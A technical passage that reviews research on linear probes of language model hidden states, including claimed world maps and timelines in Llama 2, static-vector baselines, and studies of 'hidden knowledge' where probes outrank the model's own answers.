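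To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out entire countries, centuries, American states and New York boroughs, one at a time. They scored each prediction by its proximity error. Lyon's error, for example, is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. An error of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama 2 70B, the error for places in the world rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when their country was missing from the probe's training data. For places in New York, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance. For historical figures, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

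The probe usually placed a held-out country in the right direction from the other countries but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model has its own coordinates and that the regression memorizes how to convert them into degrees. They call the result weak evidence for this, because the hidden state could also mark larger regions. A probe that had never seen a Portuguese city could still put Lisbon near Madrid if the hidden states for both cities marked them as southern European. Similarly, a probe could place a held-out century using what it learned from the centuries before and after it.

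### What the words in a name give away

The third premise, that the name alone does not reveal the answer, is false for part of the data. About a quarter of the names of world places originally included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing the last token of a common state name. The prompt still contained "Iowa", which is enough to locate the county fairly well on a world map.

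Other names give less obvious clues, because words tend to appear near related words. Researchers have long known that static word vectors, which record these associations, reflect some geography. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder recalls the classic example that the vector for "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" is close to the vector for "Rome".

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from static Word2Vec vectors and from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They compared each probe's error with that of a control probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With linear probes, the error was 50 percent lower than the control's for Word2Vec, 56 percent lower for the larger BERT, which was the best language model, and 36 percent lower for GPT-2. With nonlinear probes, Word2Vec did best. Average errors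 were thousands of kilometers for all the models. Gurnee and Tegmark thought the errors were this large probably because the largest language model had only 345 million parameters.

Barenholtz ran the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's own places and historical figures, with the same type of probe and the same division into training and held-out names. Each name was represented by the average of the static vectors for its words, a list of only 300 numbers. No network processed the name, and the average ignores word order. The Llama 2 scores are Gurnee and Tegmark's:

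| Source of the vectors | World places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The static vectors account for about half of the variance. To see what the probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names in each part of the world. Names of places further east were closer to words with British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising". Names of places further west were closer to "UCLA", "Purdue" and "Anaheim". Names of southern places were closer to "dengue". Similarity to the most strongly correlated of these words had a correlation of 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

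Llama 2 still does much better, and this advantage comes from its layers. Before the first layer, the model looks up a learned vector for each token, and these vectors are static too. Barenholtz averaged them over the tokens in each name and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as with the other static vectors. By the 24th layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78. Compressing the hidden states to 300 numbers, which is a better check than repeating the coordinates, lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, so their greater length explains very little of the gain.

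### Vectors for people instead of words

The layers may identify whom a name refers to. The average of the vectors for "John" and "Adams" is the same for the American president and the composer, and it also reflects every other John and every other Adams.

Barenholtz therefore tried a different kind of static vector, from a collection called Wikipedia2Vec. It has one vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words that appear around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. The president and the composer have separate articles and so have separate vectors. These vectors existed for 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the people, and all the scores below are for those names only:

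| Source of the vectors | Latitude, longitude | Median error | Year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama 2 7B on year of death, but they remain well behind Llama 2 on places. Pythia's median error on places is half that of the article vectors, although their R² scores are nearly the same. Because R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must also make more very large errors, perhaps by confusing places with similar names.

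The comparison is unfair to the language models in two ways, both of which Barenholtz accepts. Someone has already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has only the name. The article vectors were also computed from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names and is closely tied to the data on people. Barenholtz treats the vectors as an existence proof that fixed word associations can reproduce most of the probe's score, with no processing of context, once the right person has been identified.

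This answers the charge of unfairness, but in the argument, identifying the person counts as part of the language model's contribution. You can't tell from the words "John Adams" alone that one person with that name was an eighteenth-century politician, so a model that gets from the name to the politician's associations must use what it learned in training. Those associations may also be closer to dates than the term suggests. The words around a link to a person's article can include years, and a vector computed from them may reflect those years fairly directly.

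### Order within countries and centuries

A language model with a real map should be able to order places within a country as well as sort them by country. Barenholtz measured this by subtracting each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlating what was left. A probe that could identify only the country would score 0.

| Source of the vectors | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
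|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

In Barenholtz's interpretation, the language models are mainly better at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Richer word associations would achieve this, because places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people of the same century share events and vocabulary.

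For dates, however, the low correlation is weak evidence against a timeline. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years. As this accounts for 0.4 percent of the total variance, the standard deviation for all the figures is around 450 years. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama 2's predictions with the average prediction for the person's century, R² rose from 0.78 to 0.94. The scatter within centuries was therefore responsible for about 16 percent of the variance, which makes its standard deviation about 180 years. If the model had a perfectly even timeline, blurred by that much noise, the correlation within centuries would be only

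$$r \approx \frac{29}{\sqrt{29^2 + 180^2}} \approx 0.16$$

Llama 2's 0.12 is close to this. A blurred timeline and a set of century labels with a little extra information would give similar results on this test.

For places, the same reasoning gives about 0.5 for an evenly blurred map, and Llama 2's 0.35 and 0.23 are well below that. Here the probe does seem to separate countries better than it orders places within them. But some of the shortfall may come from the probe, because it was fitted to reduce the total error. Nearly all of that error depends on getting the country right, so weights that distinguish Lyon from Lille would reduce it very little.

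In another experiment that supports this explanation, Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country's name, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, which was almost inevitable because only about 4 percent of the variance lies within countries. But the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what the static word vectors could predict. Llama 2's hidden states therefore contain quite a lot of information about where places are within a country, and averaged word vectors account for only a small part of it.

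### Holding out continents and periods

Removing one country leaves its neighbors in the training data. For a harder test, Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn. For the historical figures, the held-out groups were five periods with equal numbers of people. The R² scores below combine the predictions for all five groups:

| Source of the vectors | Places, random split | Places, continents held out | Year of death, random split | Year of death, periods held out |
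|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48, 0.55 | −0.52, −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56, 0.60 | −0.40, −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| One vector per article | 0.79, 0.79 | −0.03, −0.68 | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.75, 0.79 | −0.31, −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89, 0.89 | −0.22, −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

When a continent was held out of the probes' training data, every probe did worse than always guessing the average location. With the Americas held out, the median longitude error for Llama 2 was 152 degrees out of a possible 180.

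This result shows that the regression had been relying heavily on labels from the same continent, but it is less clear evidence that the model has no map. A regression trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes beyond nearly all those in its training data. If the model's own map is curved, or uses axes other than latitude and longitude, a linear fit to one side of the world may predict locations on the other side badly.

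The results for held-out periods are a little easier to interpret, because the probe has training data from before and after each of the middle three. Llama 2's median errors for those three were 97 to 133 years, compared with 101 years under a random split. But GloVe's errors hardly changed either, at 156 to 183 years compared with 174. Word associations can evidently support predictions for a gap in the middle of the timeline.

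Over all five periods, however, only the two language models scored above zero. The article vectors, which had matched Llama 2 under a random split, came last. This is the clearest sign in Barenholtz's results that the language models have a more general ordering of time than the static vectors do, although an R² of 0.19 is low. The largest model in the comparison was Llama 2 7B, and a much larger one might do better.

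### Economic "understanding" in simple models

In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) question whether a successful probe justifies any claim about understanding. They get similar results from models to which nobody would attribute understanding.

Altmeyer and colleagues built their version of the world map using places from ten countries and a small, untrained neural network with random weights. The network's 500 inputs include a noisy version of each place's coordinates and 490 columns of random numbers. A ridge regression on the network's 400 hidden units still produced a rough map of held-out places.

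The comparison with Llama 2 fails at the third premise. The untrained network received the coordinates as input, and its random weights only mixed them with other numbers, whereas Llama 2 received a name. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that Llama 2's training text very probably contained coordinates or closely related facts. But if coordinates from that text appear in the hidden states, the model has learned them.

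Their next example is the yield curve, which shows the interest rates on government bonds of different durations. Economists watch its average level and its slope. Altmeyer and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which summarizes many columns of numbers in a few weighted sums, to daily rates on US Treasury bonds. The first two sums closely followed the level and the slope. They also trained a small network to predict economic growth from the yield curve, and a probe could recover the level and slope from its middle layer. The level and slope are simple functions of the input rates, so both results show how easily a probe finds such properties.

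FOMC-RoBERTa is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences from the US Federal Reserve favor higher or lower interest rates. Regressions on its hidden states predicted inflation and bond yields to some extent, but not significantly better than simple forecasts based on each series' recent values.

Altmeyer and colleagues then gave the inflation probe sentences about birds, including a warning about drifting into "hyper-hawk territory" and one about a decline in the number of doves. They reasoned that if the model understood inflation, the number of hawks should not affect the probe's prediction. But the probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about more hawks and lower inflation for sentences about fewer doves. The effect was somewhat smaller than for sentences about prices.

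This suggests that the probe had picked up the vocabulary of monetary policy, in which "hawks" want higher rates and "doves" want lower ones. But the test used only ten sentences of each kind, and it was somewhat biased. Altmeyer and colleagues wrote five and picked the rest by hand from a list generated by ChatGPT, which they had first sorted by the probe's predictions. They may therefore have favored sentences that gave the effect they were looking for.

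The result also doesn't show whether the language model could distinguish birds from prices, because the probe's behavior on very different inputs depends as much on its training sample as on the model. The probe was trained only on statements from the Federal Reserve, none of which would have required it to make that distinction. FOMC-RoBERTa's hidden states might separate the two subjects clearly, along a direction to which the probe gave no weight.

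### Encoded, but not necessarily a world model

The static vectors don't refute the claim that Llama 2 encodes dates and locations, unless "encoded" means something that only a deep network can do. Static vectors are also trained on text. GloVe's vectors predict year of death with an R² of 0.50, so they contain half a bit of usable information about it for a linear probe. The baseline shows that much of this information takes little compute to learn and requires no processing of context.

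The baseline can also be used to measure what Llama 2's layers add, in the sense of conditional usable information. Combining static vectors with Llama 2's hidden states left the R² for year of death at 0.78, the same as for the hidden states alone. GloVe alone scored 0.50. In bits, the gain is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1-0.50}{1-0.78} \approx 0.59$$

so the hidden state more than doubles the half bit that GloVe provides. The conclusion that the parameters supplied information about dates survives, provided that some of the credit for the accuracy goes to the regression's labels for other people.

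The claim that language models have a world model is harder to support. In this debate, a world model means an internal map or timeline that places things in relation to one another. Barenholtz argues that accurate probe predictions, even for held-out names, are not enough to show that language models have one, because word associations could produce the same results. Barenholtz does not deny that they have one.

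The contrast between word associations and a map may be overstated. According to Godey and colleagues, Louwerse and Benesh predicted in 2012 the positions of places in Middle-earth using only how words occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*. Word associations in a text can evidently preserve the layout of the place it describes.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how this can happen. They assume that how often two words for times or places occur together depends only on the distance between them. With *P<sub>i</sub>* for the frequency of word *i*, *P<sub>ij</sub>* for how often words *i* and *j* occur together, and *x<sub>i</sub>* for the year or location that word *i* refers to,

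$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C\big(\lvert x_i - x_j \rvert\big)$$

where *C* is a function of distance. For years, they found that it falls off roughly exponentially. Training word vectors amounts to finding the main patterns in the table of these associations. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the table has this symmetry, the main patterns are waves over time or space, and the slowest waves are the strongest.

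For historical years, the slowest wave can rise steadily from the earliest year to the latest. This half of a sine wave is nearly a straight line, so a regression on it alone would predict the year with an R² of 0.99. Faster waves correct the remaining error. A linear probe can therefore read the year from the vectors, even though they were trained only on word counts.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season. The pattern therefore does not depend on a few telling sentences. The proofs apply to static vectors, but the predicted shapes also closely matched the hidden states of large language models. If this explanation is right, static vectors contain something like a timeline too, and finding one in Llama 2 is not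 by itself evidence of anything deeper than word co-occurrence statistics.

A better test of a world model is whether it helps with something new. In the argument about Marie Curie, the regression was not fitted to her dates, but the language model's training data presumably mentions her many times. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate a model's memory of places in its training data from its ability to describe places in regions that the data left out, in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three language models on descriptions of locations from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Models that received each location as written coordinates were best at recalling descriptions from the training data. Models that received it in a numerical form that keeps nearby places close together were better at describing places in the regions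 left out.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, removed the clues in city names by replacing each name with a code like "c_1234". Park trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw a coordinate, but for most types of question, a linear probe could recover the cities' positions from the hidden states. This shows that a network can learn a map from relations between places, at least when its training data consists entirely of geometry.

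Park then took a model trained on seven types of question, whose hidden states formed a clear map of the world, and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After further training on distances involving the new cities, the model could use them in questions about distance but not in the other six types. After training on angles instead, it improved on all seven types. Both experiments started from the same network and map, so a probe of that map could not have predicted which kind of training would work.

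## When a probe does better than the model's own answers

A probe sometimes identifies the correct answer to more questions than the language model answers correctly. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reported an early example on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, where a probe on LLaMA 7B was 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers. The probe only had to classify given sentences, whereas the model had to write an answer. Researchers often conclude from such gaps that the model has knowledge that its answers don't show, but a gap could appear even if the hidden states held no information missing from its answers, because recognizing a correct answer is usually easier than producing one.

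A probe may outperform the model's own answers for several other reasons. The probe may have learned the facts from its own training labels. Correct answers may be recognizable from their wording alone. The probe may only detect which questions are easy, and another model's hidden states might show this just as well. Or the model's output may contain the same knowledge in a form that counting correct answers doesn't measure, such as the probabilities of the answers it did not give.

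### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set the hidden states and the output the same task, which is to rank possible answers to a question. They define knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. For a question *q* with correct answers *A* (including different wordings) and plausible incorrect answers *B*, a scoring function *S* gives each answer a number, and

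$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Under a given scoring function, a model has perfect knowledge of a fact if *K* is 1.

An external scoring function may use only the model's output token probabilities, while an internal one may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average *K* than every external one, by more than chance would explain. If the internal function is a probe, it must not have been trained on the tested facts.

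Gekhman and colleagues tested three external functions. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model the answer in a separate prompt, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of the letters that stand for "correct" and "incorrect".

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B:

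| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When answers are scored by the probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores higher than three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so *K* is 3/8. When they are scored by P(True), "Volvo" scores higher than two and "Volvo Buses" higher than three, so *K* is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so *K* is 1.

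The probe gave even its top answer a probability below one half, so it would have rejected all six answers if used as a yes-or-no classifier. But *K* depends only on how the answers are ranked. A much simpler rule, preferring answers that repeat a word from the question, would also have ranked all eight pairs correctly.

### Correct answers that never came up in 1,000 samples

The full experiment had roughly 1,700 questions, each about a person's spouse, a work's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each has a single answer that is hard to guess. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

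For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected the model's default answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at each step, and 1,000 more answers sampled according to the model's probabilities. A larger language model labeled the answers as correct or incorrect. For 64 percent of the questions, the exact reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand.

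The probe was a linear classifier that read the hidden state after the model had processed both the question and a candidate answer. Its 2,000 training questions came from a separate set that shared no facts with the test questions. For example, if a person was the answer to a test question about a marriage, no training question could ask about that person. Training on 1,000 questions gave very similar results.

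Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly by default. They paired each correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. If they had used whatever the model answered, right or wrong, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

The probe had a higher average *K* than any of the external functions for all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its average relative lead over the best of them was 40 percent, enough to raise a score of 0.5 to 0.7. The lead was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. The best external function was always P(True), which scores an answer by asking the model to check it. Llama's gap was small because P(True) recovered most of what the probe could find in that model.

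On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. This is unlikely to be luck. On the questions about spouses, the models produced on average more than 200 different incorrect answers per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first.

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each method of choosing an answer gave the correct one:

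| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer | 21.2% |
| The most probable of the 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| The sample that the probe scored highest | 23.7% |
| The probe's choice after adding the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge of the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing by probe instead of by probability raised the score by 1.4 points. The score rose much more, to 32.0 percent, only when someone supplied the correct answer.

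When the input includes a candidate answer, the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself, and its hidden state can draw on anything the model has stored about the candidate. As with the reversal curse, the model may have stored the fact without being able to get from the question to the answer. P(True) also includes the candidate in its input, so having the candidate there cannot explain why the probe does better than P(True).

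### Choosing from a list of options

In a multiple-choice question, the probe and the model both choose from options that include the correct answer. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained linear probes to predict the correct option from the hidden state just before the model makes its choice. Models often favor an option because of its position or symbol. To limit this bias, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats and used the one that spread the model's choices most evenly.

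The table gives the accuracy of the model's own choices, followed by the probe's gain or loss in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8%, +21.3 | 56.7%, +19.6 |
| BBQ, bias about age | 83.2%, +9.3 | 59.9%, +29.3 |
| BBQ, bias about religion | 79.6%, +0.7 | 67.6%, +10.6 |
| GSM8k, mathematics | 47.8%, +2.5 | 32.6%, +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9%, +2.6 | 58.6%, +3.4 |
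| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8%, +0.2 | 74.0%, −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2%, +0.2 | 54.7%, +0.2 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research | 72.3%, −0.3 | 75.7%, 0.0 |

The probe does much better than the models' own answers on misconceptions and some of the bias questions, but hardly any better on most tests of subject knowledge. Its lead is small on the social science and humanities questions as a group, which include macroeconomics, microeconomics and three history subjects.

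This seems to conflict with the 40 percent gap in *Inside-Out*, but the questions were different. Gekhman and colleagues asked about facts so obscure that the default answer was right only about a fifth of the time, and the scoring functions had to sort through a long list of the model's most likely errors. A gap on obscure facts also fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often fail to recall obscure facts that they can complete in context.

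The large gains on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret because the benchmark's correct answers look different from the incorrect ones. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on six features of each answer's text, such as length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers 68.9 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. According to the project's web page, 25 percent of the correct answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the incorrect ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a fine-tuned language model that saw only the options reached 83 percent. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 percent without the question on the original multiple-choice version, which often had more than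 two options.

Park and colleagues used four options per question, so these figures do not apply exactly to their results. But their probe learned from labeled TruthfulQA questions and could have picked up the same regularities. The model received only instructions and a question, so it had no labeled examples to learn from.

The bias benchmark raises a similar problem. For about half of its questions, the correct choice is that the answer can't be determined. Llama chose this option in 13 to 27 percent of cases, and the probe in 38 to 51 percent. The probe could have learned from its labels that this option is often correct in this benchmark. Most probes also transferred poorly from one dataset to another, as expected if they had partly learned patterns specific to their training dataset. There were some exceptions between similar tasks, including from TruthfulQA to the questions about age.

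### A model that answers YES every time

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for the point at which a model loses a correct internal judgment. They gave Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a proposed conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions followed. The others each differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, such as an added negation.

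The model answered YES to all 1,200 problems, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964. The problems used 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training.

They then looked at the logits behind the answers. A model that has to choose between YES and NO picks the token with the higher logit, so its answer depends on the sign of the margin

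$$m = \ell_{\text{YES}} - \ell_{\text{NO}}$$

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. All four margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time. But the valid conclusions have higher margins, so a reader who accepts YES only when the margin is above 3.5 gets all four right.

The real problems gave a similar result. Every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but the margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Raising the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50 to 81 percent on structures that Villuri and colleagues had not used to set it. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and needs no labels if you know that half of the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average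 margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 82 percent.

In larger models of the same family, the probe had almost no lead over the margin:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
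| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the probe only with these answers would have shown a substantial gap that had little to do with hidden knowledge.

The probe's AUC of 0.964 only partly reflects logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many altered conclusions are implausible on their own. The clearest evidence of logic comes from conclusions that swap the roles of two things without changing the words. On these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

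They built a second task to remove such clues completely. In it, an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge whether a statement about its final position is true. The false statements used correct final positions from other problems, so the statement alone could not reveal the answer. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a lead of 0.118. For longer paths, both were close to chance. The hidden states can therefore contain a judgment that the margin mostly fails to reflect, and the probe's lead was largest on a task that the model could only partly do.

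### Whether a threshold explains the factual results

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They show this convincingly for their logic problems. A badly placed threshold could also explain part of the gap in any study that compares a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers, but it can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*.

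The reason is that *K* depends only on the order of the answers to one question. Adding a constant *c* to every score changes no comparison:

$$S(q,a) + c > S(q,b) + c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad S(q,a) > S(q,b)$$

AUC has the same property, so Gekhman and colleagues' gap corresponds to the probe's leads of 0.076 and 0.008 on the logic problems, not to the difference between 50 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.96.

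Gekhman and colleagues had also already compared the probe with a margin. They computed P(True) from the logits of two letters, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", which gives

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_A - \ell_B)}}$$

This increases with the difference between the logits, so it ranks answers in the same order as the margin. After this control, the probe still led by 14 to 57 percent.

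The difference in task may explain why so much more remained on the factual questions than on the logic problems. The logic prompts contained everything needed to reach the answer, while the factual questions required the model to recall something obscure from training. A partly successful recall might leave traces in the hidden state that are too weak to affect the output. This explanation is speculative, but the probe's larger lead on the short grid paths gives it some support.

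Villuri and colleagues' results suggest that P(True) might underestimate the output for other reasons, including the choice of letters. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, using B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, meaning that a valid conclusion almost always scored lower than an invalid one. Gekhman and colleagues used letters in a more natural order, and P(True) was still their best external function, so a complete reversal is unlikely in their case. But using words instead of letters might have given a higher score.

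Another possibility is an offset that differs between answers. Suppose a model is readier to accept famous names, so that the score is

$$S(q,a) = v(q,a) + c(a)$$

where *v* reflects what the model knows about the question and *c* is a bonus that depends only on the answer. A single threshold would not correct this, and the bonus could change the ranking. "BMW" might beat "Volvo" on fame alone. One remedy would be to score each answer with several unrelated questions and subtract the average. A probe trained on 2,000 labeled questions could learn a correction of this kind, but P(True) had no training examples.

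P(True) also uses only two of the model's logits. *What do your logits know?* tested models that answer questions about images and found that the logits for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affect the answer, such as noise in the image. A larger set of top logits also revealed properties of the object that the question had not mentioned. A linear classifier trained on many output logits would therefore be a fairer baseline for a trained probe than P(True).

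Gekhman and colleagues showed that a linear probe trained on a model's hidden states ranks answers better than three standard methods that use the model's output. This result is narrower than the definition of hidden knowledge, which requires the probe to beat every external function.

### Clues in the wording of an answer

Villuri and colleagues also raise an objection that does not involve thresholds. In another experiment, they had models write conclusions to logic problems and trained probes on the hidden states to predict which conclusions were correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, this classifier had an AUC of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the hidden-state probe had only 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the two sets of features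 did not help. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the failures were visible in the text.

How researchers label answers can create the same problem. Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion, and 15.7 percent of the answers passed. Two language models acting as judges accepted only 5.5 percent. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so any hidden state that reflects the wording will predict them.

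These results apply less directly to *Inside-Out*, where the answers are short names and a language model judged whether each one referred to the right person or company. But comparing answers to the same question does not remove surface clues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to choose one of four answers to each question. On 32 questions that had both correct and incorrect answers, the probe chose correctly 27 times, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. A selector that saw only surface features chose correctly 24 times, and the sample was too small to tell whether the probe was really better.

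Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a score based only on an answer's wording, and their design leaves some room for the probe to use wording. The reference answers they added by hand came from a database and may look neater than many of the sampled errors. In the probe's training pairs, the correct answer was the model's default one, while the incorrect answer was sampled at a setting that makes unusual text more likely. A probe could learn to prefer ordinary, well-formed names from these pairs. It can't have learned only which answers are probable, because it did better than the probability scores and ranked some answers first that the model almost never produces.

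A good test would keep the candidate answers and change the question, much as Villuri and colleagues gave their probe the wrong premises. If the probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first when the question was about a different manufacturer's bus, it would be responding to the answer regardless of whether it was correct for that question.

Surface features do not explain every probe's success. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) built a baseline from the words and lengths of questions and answers, and found that this baseline could not account for its probes' results. How well surface features separate correct from incorrect answers varies greatly between datasets. In HaluEval QA, the incorrect answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and Namjoo and colleagues' six features separate them with an AUC of 0.973. The same features are almost useless on the yes-or-no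 questions of BoolQ, with an AUC of 0.525.

### Reading another model's hidden states

Many probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, and they can succeed just by recognizing difficult questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that some of the reported success in detecting false answers comes from information in the question alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The ranking measure in *Inside-Out* avoids this problem because it compares pairs of answers to the same question.

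In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain anything about its own future success that another model's do not. To predict whether each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on that model's own hidden states and others on the hidden states of the other models. Each probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer.

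On the complete test sets, the other models' hidden states generally predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. Gemma's hidden states were slightly better than the others' at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions. But they also predicted Llama's and Qwen's success better than any other model's did besides their own, so they may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will succeed usually predicts whether Llama will too. To remove this overlap, they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

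On those factual questions, a model's own hidden states did better than other models' hidden states for all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with it coming from the model's attempts to recall the fact. A model's own hidden states had no advantage in mathematics, and on one of the two mathematical datasets the other models' hidden states were usually better.

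Ashuach and colleagues put the factual gap at about 5 percent. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

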